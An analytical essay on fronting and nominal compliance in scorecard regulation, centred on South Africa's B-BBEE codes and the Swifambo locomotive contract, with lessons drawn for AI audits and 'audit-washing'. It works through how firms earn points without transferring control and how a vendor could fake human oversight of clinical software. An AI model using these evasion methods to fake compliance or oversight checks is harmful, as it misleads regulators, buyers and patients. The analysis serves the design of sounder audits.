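# Fronting and nominal compliance in scorecard regulation: lessons for AI audits and certification

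## How scorecard regulation works and how a firm can comply in name only

Scorecard regulation makes a benefit, such as a public contract or access to a market, depend on a score, rating or certificate. A government or private body turns what it wants from firms into a list of measurable items and rewards the firms that do well on it. Some firms respond by changing how they work, while others practise nominal compliance, which means meeting the formal criteria without changing the conduct or distribution of power that the rule-makers meant to change. One common form is fronting, in which a firm presents a person or another firm as owner, manager or contractor to gain a status, while others keep the control or the benefit. Control here means the practical power to make, block or reverse important decisions, whoever holds the title.

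Three regimes have a long history of nominal compliance. South Africa scores firms on black economic empowerment, giving points for criteria such as black ownership, black managers and training. State bodies and private companies both favour suppliers with good scores. A front is a firm that earns these points through black shareholders or directors who have no real say.

Commercial agencies grade companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, and investors use these ratings to decide what to buy. The usual complaint about the ratings is greenwashing, in which a company appears environmentally better than its conduct warrants.

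Under procurement preferences, governments reserve contracts for firms of a certain ownership, size or location, or give those firms an advantage in bidding. In the typical abuse, called a pass-through, an eligible firm wins the contract, passes the work to an ineligible one, and keeps a fee.

Audits and certificates for AI systems are newer, but critics already have a term, "audit-washing", for using an inadequate audit to lend credibility to a system or an organisation.

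### The chain from goal to benefit

All these regimes follow the same sequence: a public goal, a criterion, an indicator, evidence, a verifier, a certificate and a benefit. Suppose a health authority's goal is for doctors to have the final say over software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Its criterion is that every vendor must put a qualified clinician in charge of releasing new versions. The indicator, the measurable item that a scorecard counts as a sign of its goal, is a clinical safety officer who signs off each release. The evidence is an employment contract and a file of signed forms. A verifier (the auditor, rating agency or certification body that checks the evidence and issues the result) reads the file and awards a certificate with grade A for human oversight. The benefit is the right to bid for hospital contracts.

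A firm can comply in name only at every step from goal to criterion to indicator to evidence. The goal concerned doctors at the bedside, but the criterion concerns a doctor at the vendor, so a vendor can fully meet it and still ship software that nobody in the emergency room can overrule. The criterion requires the vendor's doctor to be in charge, but the indicator only requires her to sign. The vendor can meet the indicator by hiring a retired physician for two days a month to sign whatever the head of engineering has already decided to release. The evidence is weaker still, since a signature doesn't show whether she read the form or could have refused.

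A verifier paid by the vendor then compares the forms with the list of releases and finds none missing. Some schemes skip this step and accept a self-declaration, a status that the applicant obtains on its own statement. The certificate scope (the products, units, sites and period that a certificate covers) may include only version 2 of the software, while the hospital is buying version 3. Finally, the hospital's purchasing officer takes the A as proof that doctors control the software and signs the contract.

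Nobody in this story forged anything, so the authority would need a substance test to catch the vendor. This is a rule based on who actually decides, does the work and benefits, regardless of what the documents show. An auditor applying it would ask the physician when she last stopped a release, then check that the release was in fact withheld.

The European Union's AI Act contains a real example of this chain. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, complete a conformity assessment and attach a CE label. In certain cases a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, examines the documentation and development procedures. The paper also reports that AI developers tend to regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. The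 evidence link is therefore weak even when nobody intends to deceive.

### Fraud, honest failure and the lawful minimum

Nominal compliance has three neighbours, and a scheme that confuses them will punish the wrong firms.

Fraud requires a false statement, but a firm can comply in name only without making one. If a vendor's physician signs decisions that others have already made, every page in its file may be true, whereas forging the signature would be fraud. In practice, nominal compliance often involves fraud too, because an applicant usually has to declare somewhere that the officer really decides. McBarnet's *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?* (2006) examines creative compliance, which follows the letter of the rules while using accounting and business structures that hide a company's true condition. A rule that penalises only false statements will miss much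 of it.

Honest failure is harder for outsiders to distinguish from deliberate evasion. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied corporate social responsibility policies at 17 multinational firms. They matched the firms by industry and size into pairs and triads, each with at least one firm that carried out its policies and one that mostly announced them. They interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and unions. Where outsiders could not see inside the firm, the gap between policy and practice was deliberate and depended on what managers thought was in their interest. Where outsiders made conflicting demands, the gap tended to emerge unplanned, as managers who disagreed about what was expected of them each found a local solution. The study cannot show how common either pattern is, because the researchers chose the firms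 for their contrasts. It does show that an auditor cannot infer a motive from an unused policy alone. In the hospital example, a vendor would be muddling through if it gave its physician a real veto but then opened a second development office whose staff did not know about her.

Doing only the minimum the law requires is another distinct case. A vendor may give the physician full power over the one product the rule names and none over any other. The vendor has then changed its conduct exactly as far as the rule required, so if the authority dislikes the result, it should rewrite the criterion.

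### Why form and practice come apart

The classic account is *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which argues that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and charts because the society around them considers these structures proper. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival, whether or not the work improves. Theorists of the time assumed that organisations have such structures to coordinate work, but field researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules and nobody carried out the decisions.

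Such rules are general and can fit particular work badly. A bus company, for example, must serve its required routes even when there are no passengers. Close supervision would only record the mismatch, so organisations let their actual work differ from their formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals, keep goals vague and treat inspection as a formality. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals count treatment rather than cures.

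Meyer and Rowan insist that the confidence which holds such organisations together is "in no way fraudulent", because people behind the façade often work hard to make things come out right. They also observe that funders and customers, too, avoid looking closely, and extend what the article calls a "logic of confidence and good faith". Decoupling should be weakest where outsiders can examine the product itself. A buyer or a government can test each car, but nobody can discredit a high-school graduate so easily. Like the graduate, human oversight of software looks hard to test. The article illustrates its argument rather than testing it, but later work on American law describes outsiders accepting formal compliance in the same way. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, found that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies became symbols of compliance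 with anti-discrimination law inside organisations, and then shaped what judges counted as compliance. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, noted that many branches of US law reduce a firm's liability if it can show an "effective" internal compliance structure, and argued that little evidence linked such structures to less misconduct.

Verifiers also contribute to nominal compliance. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, argued that politicians' demands for accountability had outrun what audits can deliver, and that audits impose their own values on the organisations they examine. Auditors can often examine only something related to what matters. Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, made this point about British universities, where the audit was less concerned with students' education than with the institution's provision for it. In *Modelling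 the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), Power describes how organisations build control systems and reporting lines so that someone can inspect them, and how staff who know that the resulting figures distort their work come to treat them as plain facts. He also makes a point that critics of box-ticking tend to overlook, which is that an audit trail can make a value such as safety or diversity more visible inside the organisation than it would otherwise be. For example, a clinical safety officer's post may exist only on paper at first, but someone could later give it real authority.

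Goodhart's law explains why a good indicator may not stay good. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 while writing about British monetary policy. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that early research had suggested a fairly stable relation between the money supply and later movements in output and prices. Goodhart's point was that such a regularity collapses when a government uses it for control. The law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." In the hospital example, before any scheme existed, the vendors that employed a clinical safety officer were probably the ones that cared what clinicians thought. Once contracts depend on having an officer, every vendor has one, and employing one no longer distinguishes the vendors that care.

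Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, set the problem out formally. A regulator has a goal G that it cannot observe, so it uses a proxy M and admits everyone for whom M reaches some threshold c. They separate four ways in which this goes wrong:

- **Regressional.** If M equals G plus random noise, choosing high scorers also chooses lucky ones. Where G and the noise follow bell curves of equal width, a firm that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point above average on the goal.
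- **Extremal.** A relation that held among ordinary scores breaks down among extreme ones.
- **Causal.** The regulator's own intervention changes the relation, as when a teacher drills pupils in test-taking and their marks stop reflecting what they know.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with other aims acts on the measure, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect the reward for dead ones.

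Fronting is adversarial, so it needs a different remedy from noise. More data or a finer scale can reduce noise, but a firm that designs its structure to score well on the indicator will do the same with a finer scale.

The damage depends on how far a score can stray from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure ever higher is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large gaps occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. They find that dependence does not change the result when large values of both are rare, but they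 also give an example of over-optimisation where the goal has a light tail and the discrepancy a heavy one. Neither paper models certification, but a front is a very large discrepancy that somebody has created on purpose. It earns full marks without transferring control, and it wins its contract at the expense of a competitor that did transfer control.

So far the gap has been between what a firm has on paper and what it does. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this the gap between policy and practice, and argue that a gap between means and ends has become more common and matters more. In a means-ends gap, the firm carries out the policy, but the policy does not produce the intended result. For example, the physician holds a real veto and uses it, but patients are no safer because the dangerous errors appear only at the bedside. Bromley and Powell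 expect organisations in this position to grow more complex, reform themselves endlessly and divert resources from their core work.

Measures that stop firms from adopting a standard in name only can also make the standard less likely to achieve its goal. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that this happens with sustainability standards, such as labels for timber and fish. Where outsiders can hardly see what firms do, a standard-setter needs concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives to prevent sham adoption. But these fields are also complicated and varied, so uniform rules fit many sites badly and leave firms little room to find what works. Wijen thinks designers can reduce this trade-off but not remove it. He suggests writing key rules with the whole system in mind, getting firms to adopt the goal as their own, and allowing special rules for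 special settings. His argument is conceptual, and the studies he cites disagree on whether sustainability standards improve outcomes, with some finding positive effects and others finding none or negative ones.

### When nominal compliance pays

Wijen also remarks that firms may be tempted to take the benefits of a standard without bearing its costs. To see how strong that temptation is, let B be the benefit of the certificate, r the cost of real compliance, f the cost of nominal compliance, p the chance of detection and F the penalty. Suppose a firm loses B if it is detected.

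A firm that complies in earnest ends up with B − r. A firm that complies in name pays f for certain, keeps B with probability 1 − p, and pays F with probability p. Its expected result is (1 − p)B − f − pF, which equals B − f − p(B + F). The nominal route is better when B − f − p(B + F) is greater than B − r, or, after cancelling B on both sides:

**r − f > p(B + F)**

The left side is the saving from faking, and the right side is the expected loss. Suppose a full-time physician with a real veto costs the vendor 10, including delayed releases, and the retired one costs 2, so faking saves 8. If the hospital contracts are worth 30 and the fine is 10, then B + F is 40, and faking pays whenever p is below 8/40, or 20%.

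Here p is the chance that someone discovers the truth, which differs from the chance of an audit. If a verifier visits every vendor every year but reads only the forms, p may stay close to zero. One way to raise p is a backcheck, in which someone other than the auditor repeats the auditor's measurement unannounced.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that a firm loses B if it is caught. If the vendor has already completed the contract and keeps the money, it risks only the fine, so the condition becomes r − f > pF and faking pays up to a detection rate of 80%. The original inequality also doesn't apply to a vendor whose real compliance would cost more than the contracts are worth, say 35, because its honest alternative is to stay out and earn nothing. That vendor gains from faking whenever B − f exceeds p(B + F), here 28 against 40p, so it enters at any detection rate below 70%.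 A scheme can therefore check often enough to keep an ordinary applicant honest and still attract the firms that are furthest from real compliance.

The model assumes that a firm is a single decision-maker that cares only about money. Reputation can change the calculation in either direction, since exposure may drive away a vendor's other customers, which works like a larger F, or the news may never get beyond the regulator. Wijen lists moral motives and the wish for recognition alongside material ones, and some firms would comply even if p were zero. The inequality also doesn't describe the muddling firms that Crilly and colleagues found, where nobody weighed faking against compliance.

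If verifiers wrongly fail an honest firm with probability e, and that firm loses as much as one caught faking, honesty is worth B − r − e(B + F), and faking pays when r − f > (p − e)(B + F). With e at 5%, the vendor in the example fakes at any detection rate below 25% instead of 20%. If a verifier becomes stricter without becoming more accurate, so that p and e rise by the same amount, faking is deterred no more than before.

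## South Africa's empowerment scorecard and how a front earns its points

Broad-Based Black Economic Empowerment (B-BBEE) is South Africa's main policy for undoing the economic legacy of apartheid. According to the preamble of the *Broad-Based Black Economic Empowerment Act, 2003*, apartheid used race to control access to productive resources and skills, and the economy still keeps most South Africans from owning productive assets. Under the law, Africans, Coloureds and Indians count as black if they are citizens by birth or descent, or qualified for citizenship before 27 April 1994, the day of the first democratic election.

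The policy works mainly through purchasing. State bodies must consider a firm's B-BBEE status when they buy goods, grant licences or sell assets. A firm that sells to them earns part of its own score by buying from suppliers with good scores, so it asks its suppliers for proof, and they ask theirs. As a result, a caterer that has never sold to the government may need a certificate to keep a private client.

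### From points to procurement

The trade minister sets the arithmetic in the Codes of Good Practice. Under the Department of Trade and Industry's *Amended Code Series 000, Statement 000* (2019), firms with annual revenue of R50 million or more use a "generic" scorecard with five elements. The current weights, which appear beside proposed changes in the Department of Trade, Industry and Competition's *Draft Statement 000* (2026), are:

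| Element | Points | Bonus | What earns them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 25 | – | Votes, dividends and debt-free shares in black hands |
| Management control | 19 | – | Black directors, managers and employees with disabilities |
| Skills development | 20 | 5 | Training for black people |
| Enterprise and supplier development | 40 | 4 | Buying from and supporting empowered or black-owned firms |
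| Socio-economic development | 5 | – | Projects that give black people access to the economy |
| Total | 109 | 9 | |

A verifier adds up the points and converts them into a level. The level determines how much of its spending a customer may count towards its own procurement target. The bands below come from the Department of Trade and Industry's *Amended Code Series 000* (2013). The 2019 revision gives Levels 1, 2 and 4 the same percentages.

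| Points | Level | Spending a customer may count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 1 | 135% |
| 95 to under 100 | 2 | 125% |
| 90 to under 95 | 3 | 110% |
| 80 to under 90 | 4 | 100% |
| 75 to under 80 | 5 | 80% |
| 70 to under 75 | 6 | 60% |
| 55 to under 70 | 7 | 50% |
| 40 to under 55 | 8 | 10% |
| Under 40 | Non-compliant | 0% |

A company that pays R1 million to a Level 2 supplier can therefore count R1.25 million, but only R100,000 if the supplier is at Level 8. Separate procurement rules, which are also changing, determine how much a level counts in a state tender. Bulbulia (2026) reported in *Stakeholders proffer suggestions for public procurement reforms* that the B-BBEE Commission, which oversees the B-BBEE Act, and two other bodies had made a joint submission to the National Treasury on draft regulations under the Public Procurement Act.

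The 25 ownership points have three parts. Voting rights bring 6 points: 4 if black people hold 25% of the votes plus one vote, and 2 if black women hold 10%. Economic interest, meaning a claim to dividends or similar returns, brings 11. Of these, 4 are for a 25% black share and 2 for a 10% share held by black women. Another 3 are for a 3% share held by employee schemes or by groups such as young, rural or unemployed black people, and 2 are for a 2% share held by newcomers to share ownership. The last 8 points are for net value, which is the value of black owners' shares minus the debt they took on to buy them. A firm that gets halfway to a target earns half the points for that target.

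A large firm drops one level if it earns less than 40% of the points for net value, skills or any of the three categories of supplier development. Management control, the element closest to measuring who runs the firm, has no such minimum. A firm with no black managers would still score 99 points and reach Level 2 if it earned full marks, including bonuses, on every other element.

Several industries have their own codes, which replace the generic codes, and firms can exploit the choice. According to the Parliament of South Africa, many technology companies reportedly file under the generic codes even though their sector's code takes precedence. Sector codes can also be challenged in court. Ryan (2026) reported in *High court sets aside Tau's decision to gazette legal sector BEE code* that four large law firms and the trade union Solidarity had won their cases against the legal profession's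 code, though the court did not decide whether its provisions were lawful.

### A small firm moves 51% of its shares

Smaller firms have an easier route. Any firm with annual revenue of R10 million or less is an "exempted micro-enterprise" and has Level 4 automatically. An electrical contractor with revenue of R8 million therefore has Level 4 even if its white founder owns every share. If the founder registers 51% of the shares in the name of his black foreman, the firm moves up to Level 2, and if he registers all of them, it moves up to Level 1.

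A contractor with revenue of R30 million has more to gain, because firms with revenue between R10 million and R50 million don't get an automatic level. Suppose a verifier awards it 60 points for training, suppliers and other elements, but none for ownership. Those points would put it at Level 7, but it drops to Level 8 because it has no points for net value, which is part of ownership. Once black people own 51% of the firm, it can submit a sworn affidavit instead of being scored.

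| Contractor's revenue | Before | After 51% moves on paper |
|---|---|---|
| R8 million | Level 4, 100%, by affidavit | Level 2, 125%, by affidavit |
| R30 million | Level 8, 10%, after verification | Level 2, 125%, by affidavit |

The larger contractor's customers can now count 12.5 times as much of what they pay it, and the contractor no longer needs a verifier. The exemption presumably exists to spare small black-owned firms the cost of an audit, but it lets a firm avoid scrutiny by claiming to be black-owned, which is the claim that most needs checking.

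The affidavit is a self-declaration, though lying in it is a crime. On the Western Cape Government's *Sworn Affidavit* for firms the size of the larger contractor, an owner or director fills in the percentages of black ownership, confirms the revenue band and ticks a level. A commissioner of oaths signs the form, which is then valid for 12 months. The form has a yes-or-no question on whether the signatory considers the oath binding on their conscience, but none on who approves budgets, appoints managers or declares dividends. A buyer who receives it has only the signatory's sworn statement of the ownership percentages on the date of signing.

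The Codes set a higher standard than the affidavit form. Statement 000 starts from the principle that substance takes precedence over legal form. Under the definitions in the Department of Trade and Industry's *Codes of Good Practice on Broad Based Black Economic Empowerment* (2019), a firm is "51% Black Owned" only if black people hold 51% of both the exercisable voting rights and the economic interest, and if it has earned every net-value point. An exercisable voting right is one "not subject to any limit". If the foreman has signed an agreement always to vote as the founder tells him, he holds no such right and the affidavit is false. The weakness here is in the evidence, because the criterion would exclude this front if anyone applied it.

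Other side agreements let the foreman keep his vote but make it useless. A shareholders' agreement can require the founder's consent to any budget, loan, appointment or large contract, so the foreman can block decisions but can't pass any without the founder. A management contract can pay another company owned by the founder to run the firm. If the firm earns R1 million before a management fee of R900,000, R100,000 remains, and the foreman's 51% entitles him to R51,000, about 5% of what the business earned. A dividend clause can delay even that payment until, for example, the firm has repaid a loan from the founder.

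The foreman owns 51% of the company throughout, but the founder still makes every decision that matters. Yet each of these clauses also has honest uses. Minority shareholders often ask for vetoes, and lenders often restrict dividends. One could also dispute whether a veto counts as a "limit" on someone else's vote. An auditor would have to read the agreements together and find out how the parties use them, but nobody is assigned to do this for a firm with an affidavit.

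### What a larger firm can gain the same way

A firm above R50 million cannot use the affidavit, so a verifier looks at its documents. Suppose such a firm is worth R100 million and has 66 points from the other four elements. With no black shareholders, it would be at Level 7, lowered to Level 8 for lack of net value. Its owners then sell 20% to a black man and 10% to a black woman of 28, neither of whom has held shares before. She counts as a woman, a young person and a newcomer, so together the two investors meet every target for votes and economic interest. The firm gains 17 points from this change in the share register, provided the verifier sees no side agreement that undoes it.

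Net value is harder to feign. Let V be the value of the firm, v the value of the black investors' shares and d what they still owe for them. The points, up to a maximum of 8, are

**8 × (v − d) / (25% × t × V)**

where t is a time factor that rises in steps from 10% in the first year to 100% in the ninth. (A second formula caps the result for firms with less than 25% black economic interest, which doesn't matter here.)

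If the owners lent the investors the full price of R30 million, v − d is zero and so is the score. The firm's 83 points would put it at Level 4, but it drops to Level 5 for missing the floor. Paying off R1 million in the first year earns 3.2 points, exactly the floor, and restores Level 4. If the firm's value stays the same, the investors must have repaid R10 million by the ninth year to earn the same 3.2 points, and R25 million to earn full marks. A sale on credit that nobody intends to complete will therefore lower the score, unless the firm's value grows fast enough to outweigh the debt.

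However, the formula subtracts only debt that the investors took on to buy the shares. If the owners give the shares away, with a private understanding that the investors will hand back the dividends, d is zero and the firm earns all 8 points at once, which brings it to 91 points and Level 3. The owners have given away R30 million on paper, and an investor may decide to keep it. Net value thus makes fronting riskier for the people who arrange it, but it doesn't measure control.

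The management points vary in the same way. Six of the 19 are for seats and votes on the board and for executive directorships, and 3 more are for other executives. A firm can hand out these titles without giving the holders any say. The remaining 10 are for managers from senior to junior level and for employees with disabilities, so a firm has to employ people to earn these points, even if it then ignores those people. Training and supplier development points similarly require a firm to spend money or forge invoices.

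If black people own 51% of a holding company, the Codes allow a firm to count that company's whole stake as black-owned. The firm can do this only once in its chain of ownership. If the holding company owns just over 25% of the firm, the firm earns the full 8 points for black votes and economic interest, although black people's actual share is about 13%. Firms that use this rule are doing the lawful minimum. They cannot use it to meet the 51% test for small firms.

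### The recognised forms of fronting

South African officials distinguish three forms of fronting, and one firm can practise all of them. In window-dressing, a firm appoints black people or gives them shares but keeps them out of its core work. The foreman would be an example if he had the title of managing director but still spent his days wiring houses and never saw the accounts.

Benefit diversion occurs when a firm wins business because of its B-BBEE status but the proceeds don't reach black people in the proportions that the legal documents promise. The R900,000 management fee is one example. Trusts and broad-based ownership schemes can also divert benefits, because the Codes let them define beneficiaries as a class, such as the residents of a district, without naming anyone. The B-BBEE Commission's *More than 680 cases of fronting place pressure on success of B-BBEE* lists schemes with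 non-existent participants among the trends the regulator had found. The Codes' safeguards include requirements that at least half of a broad-based scheme's fiduciaries be independent and that 85% of the benefits go to black people, but an auditor can check these against the scheme's papers without meeting a beneficiary.

An opportunistic intermediary is a firm that lends its good level to another business, typically by signing a contract it lacks the staff or equipment to perform. The terms often specify whom it must buy from. The best-known case is Swifambo, which won a contract to supply locomotives to the state passenger railway. Joint ventures can spread an unverified status in a similar way. The Codes credit a micro or small firm that is 51% black-owned with 95 points when it enters a joint venture. If it takes 40% of a venture with a partner that scores 50, the venture scores 0.4 ×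 95 + 0.6 × 50 = 68 points. That gives it Level 7 instead of the partner's Level 8, based partly on an affidavit. The venture's certificate covers only that project.

According to the Commission, fronting structures range from firms with one or two shareholders to chains of companies that claim thousands of black participants. Some firms bought certificates from dishonest verification agencies. The Commission also found that some black participants were willing, so a system that relies on victims to report fronting may miss these cases.

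### How common is fronting?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how common fronting is. The Commission's most detailed complaint figures date from about October 2020, when its then head, Zodwa Ntuli, reported 822 complaints since 2016. Of these, 687 concerned fronting, 70 concerned false certificates and 42 were contractual disputes. The Commission had finalised 386 cases. It had referred 22 cases to the companies registry and seven to prosecutors and the police. It had gone to court itself in seven. Six firms had asked the High Court to review its actions.

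The seven criminal referrals are about 2% of the finalised cases, and a referral is only an early step towards a conviction. The law allows severe penalties, with up to ten years in prison for a person and a fine of up to 10% of annual turnover for a firm, which would be R800,000 for the smaller contractor. Offenders also face less bad publicity than they might, because the Act restricts the Commission's power to publish its findings, as Ntuli complained.

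These numbers do not measure how many firms are fronts. A complaint requires somebody who knows about the arrangement, objects to it and is willing to say so. The foreman may be content with his R51,000, or afraid of losing his job. But a losing bidder may accuse an honest competitor, and several people may report the same firm. More publicity or more trust in the Commission could raise the number of complaints even as fronting declined. The low number of referrals could mean that most complaints were unfounded, or that the Commission could not prove them or preferred other remedies.

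The Commission's report on 2013 to 2023, launched in July 2026, draws on 28,131 certificates from 56 verification agencies, according to Polity's *Report reveals measurable, but uneven progress on South Africa's transformation goals* (2026). The average ownership score rose from 12.4 points in 2013 to 19.2 in 2018 and 21.4 in 2023, which is 86% of the 25 points on the generic scorecard. Management control improved until 2018 and then stalled, reaching only about 54% of the available points in 2023. Boards and top management changed little over the decade. The 2013 figures call for caution because the current scorecard appeared only in October of that year and firms could keep using the previous one for a while.

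If fronts were common, one would expect a gap like this, with black people owning companies that others run. The Commission had previously observed that a firm can score full points for ownership and very low on management control, as Engineering News reported in *BBBEE Commission report shows little progress year-on-year on transformation*.

The gap also has innocent explanations. One is that the targets differ, from 25% for black shareholders' votes to 50% for black directors' votes, 60% for other black executives and 88% for black junior managers. A firm in which black people hold just over 25% of the shares and exactly 25% of the votes on the board earns all 4 points for shareholders' votes but only 1 of the 2 points for directors' votes, although ownership and control match almost perfectly. Ownership can also change faster than management, because shares can be transferred in a day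 but a senior engineer or finance director needs years of experience. Many shareholders, whatever their race, don't want to manage the companies they invest in. And averages for the whole economy do not show whether the firms with high ownership scores are the ones with low management scores.

A small gap does not clear a firm either, because a front that hands out titles as well as shares will score well on both. An auditor can use the gap to decide which firms to visit first, but should not treat it as a finding.

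The certificates also omit firms that take the cheapest route, an affidavit, because those firms have no certificate from a verification agency. Among firms with certificates, construction and transport had two of the highest compliance rates in 2023, at 81% and 80%, yet both industries were among the main sources of fronting complaints in 2020. Perhaps firms there depend more on state contracts, which would give them more reason both to comply and to fake compliance, but the published figures do not show whether this is the case.

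### The dispute over whether the policy works

The Commission concludes that B-BBEE has not failed, and the scores give that conclusion a fair amount of support. Between 2013 and 2023, average scores rose from 17% to over 60% of the available points for skills development, and from 19% to 66% for enterprise and supplier development. These elements mostly reward spending on people and firms, which is harder to fake than a shareholder. The Commission also reports that about a quarter of small and large firms were non-compliant in 2023, and that non-compliance was above 60% in property and financial services. Its commissioner, Tshediso Matona, wants stronger implementation and better evidence.

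allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reported a broader defence from Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in the Presidency, who argued that the constitution requires redress and that the policy is working, since 3.4 million black South Africans now belong to a middle class that the law barred their parents from joining. The Presidency has also cited the growth of the black middle class as progress that justifies reforming B-BBEE rather than abandoning it. That growth is real progress, but some of it would have followed the end of apartheid's job and education laws under any policy, so it doesn't show what the scorecard contributed.

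Some critics share the goal of empowerment but reject the regulations. Codera (2026) argues that B-BBEE regulations have been a key reason why South Africans of all races are worse off than they would otherwise be. It starts from investment, which at 14% of GDP is too low to replace the country's worn-out capital, and without investment there can be no lasting growth in incomes. If that is right, even honest compliance would be harmful. As with the middle-class figures, the argument is hard to test because it depends on how much firms would have invested without the rules, which nobody can observe directly.

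Others think the policy changes too little. Pali Lehohla, a former head of the national statistics office, told a conference in November 2026 that compliance-focused empowerment was not enough while economic power remained concentrated, especially in mining and finance (SAnews, *B-BBEE must deliver meaningful economic benefits*, 2026). He would rather direct investment to particular places, to build local supply chains and create jobs. Employment data partly support his point about who holds power. Bizcommunity's *EE reporting falls while workplace transformation stalls at top levels* put white people's share of top management at up to seven times their share of the economically active population, though 48.4% fewer employers had reported.

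Poor data hamper both sides. The B-BBEE Commission (2022) put black ownership at 29.5% in 2021, down from 31% the year before. The trade minister, Parks Tau, put it at 45.8% for 2023, according to Acts Online's *dtic Outlines Transformation Fund Capitalisation and B-BBEE Compliance Figures* (2026). A rise of 16 percentage points in two years is hard to believe, and it seems more likely that the two figures cover different firms or use different methods. The number of compliance reports has also fallen. In Bizcommunity's *Downturn in submissions*, the Commission blamed the lack of consequences for listed companies and public bodies that fail to submit them. It asked for penalties and for a rule requiring verification agencies to upload every certificate.

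The government now says it wants certificates to reflect who really controls a firm. SAnews' *B-BBEE must be about ownership that earns real control* (2026) reports Tau's promise to move "from compliance to outcomes" in a review that was still under way in November 2026. The drafts his department published for comment in January 2026 would mainly change how firms earn points by spending. Padayachy (2026), in *Draft Gazette 54032 Introduces Sweeping Changes to B-BBEE Codes*, explains that a firm could earn 20 points by paying 3% of its after-tax profit into a Transformation Fund for black-owned businesses. Such a payment is easy to verify, but it would not change the firm's shareholders or managers. The Department of Trade, Industry and Competition's *Schedule 1* (2026) keeps the existing definition of a 51% black-owned firm, and under the draft Statement 000 the two contractors could still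 use an affidavit to prove that they meet it.

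## Proving that an owner or partner has no real control

A share register or an affidavit shows who owns a firm. To prove that the firm is a front, an investigator has to show that the owner, or the firm that won the contract, makes no important decisions. South Africa has had a legal definition of fronting since October 2014, when a 2013 amendment came into force. The judgments on Swifambo's R3.5 billion locomotive contract show how courts apply that definition.

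### What the Act forbids

South Africa's B-BBEE Act defines a "fronting practice" with a general clause and four specific situations. The general clause covers any transaction, arrangement or conduct that "directly or indirectly undermines or frustrates" the Act's objectives or the implementation of its provisions. The definition includes the following situations but is not limited to them:

- A firm appoints black people but discourages or inhibits them from taking a substantial part in its core activities.
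- The economic benefits of a firm's B-BBEE status do not reach black people in the ratio that the legal documents specify.
- A firm enters into a legal relationship with a black person to reach a certain B-BBEE level, without granting the economic benefits one would reasonably expect from that person's position.
- A firm makes an agreement with another firm to gain or improve B-BBEE status, and there are significant limits on the identity of suppliers or customers, or the business is unlikely to survive on its resources, or the terms are not fair and at arm's length.

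The general clause may cover arrangements that the specific rules miss. The electrical contractor's foreman had a 51% stake that brought him about 5% of the earnings. The rule about ratios may not help him, because he does receive 51% of the dividends, as the documents promise. The rule about reasonable benefits probably does, since a majority owner would expect more. Suppose instead that the founder pays a black investor generously, gives her no post in the firm and makes every decision himself. A prosecutor might then have only the general clause left, because the investor receives her benefits and nobody has "appointed" her to anything.

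It is a crime to engage knowingly in a fronting practice, to misrepresent a firm's B-BBEE status, or to give a verifier or state body false information about it. The Act extends "knowingly" to people who reasonably ought to have known the facts, or ought to have investigated them. A director who signs a management contract without reading it may therefore be guilty. Anyone convicted faces a fine or prison and is barred from doing business with the state for ten years. If a company is convicted, a court may limit the ban to the directors, members or shareholders who broke the law.

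Verifiers and procurement officials who become aware of any of these offences must report them to law enforcement or risk up to 12 months in prison. Parliament extended the meaning of "knowing", "knowingly" and "knows", but the reporting duty uses the phrase "becomes aware". On a plain reading, a verifier who never asks for the side agreements therefore has nothing to report, and asking for them exposes the verifier to legal risk.

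Before the amendment, prosecutors had to treat fronting as common-law fraud, which requires an intentional misrepresentation that causes actual or potential harm. *Interpretation of "fronting practice"* (Gerber and Van Eck, 2019) reports that the trade minister and others blamed the state's poor conviction rate on this strict requirement. A front's documents can all be true, and an official who knows about the arrangement has not been deceived.

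### The Swifambo contract

The state-owned Passenger Rail Agency of South Africa (PRASA) invited bids for locomotives in November 2011. Earlier that year it had taken advice on its needs from Vossloh, a locomotive maker in Spain. GroundUp's *Appeal Court strikes down infamous locomotive contract* reports that PRASA's chief executive, Lucky Montana, told an unqualified employee to write the specifications, which matched Vossloh's locomotives. Vossloh could not bid on its own because it was not based in South Africa.

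In March 2012 PRASA chose Swifambo, a black-owned company with no railway experience. GroundUp reports that Swifambo was created 20 days before it bid, though its registration number dates from 2010, which suggests that its owners took over a shelf company. Polity's *Zondo Commission* (2021) reports that a forensic investigator later told the commission, the official inquiry into state corruption, that Swifambo had R60 in its bank account before PRASA's money arrived.

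PRASA signed the contract on 25 March 2013 and paid R460 million eleven days later. TimesLIVE's *Prasa's tall trains, tall stories and gravy trains laid bare* (2021) reports that R290 million went on to Vossloh 116 days afterwards.

PRASA's contract was for 70 locomotives at R3.5 billion including VAT, according to the judge in a later tax case, Lenyai (2026), in *Ndyamara N.O. and Others v CSARS*. Swifambo's account to the High Court also adds up to 70, with 25 locomotives delivered and another 45 partly built, but the parties to the tax case agreed that it had delivered only 13. Daily Maverick (2024) reports an order of 88, based on testimony to a parliamentary committee, but that is roughly the number PRASA had planned to buy before it invited bids.

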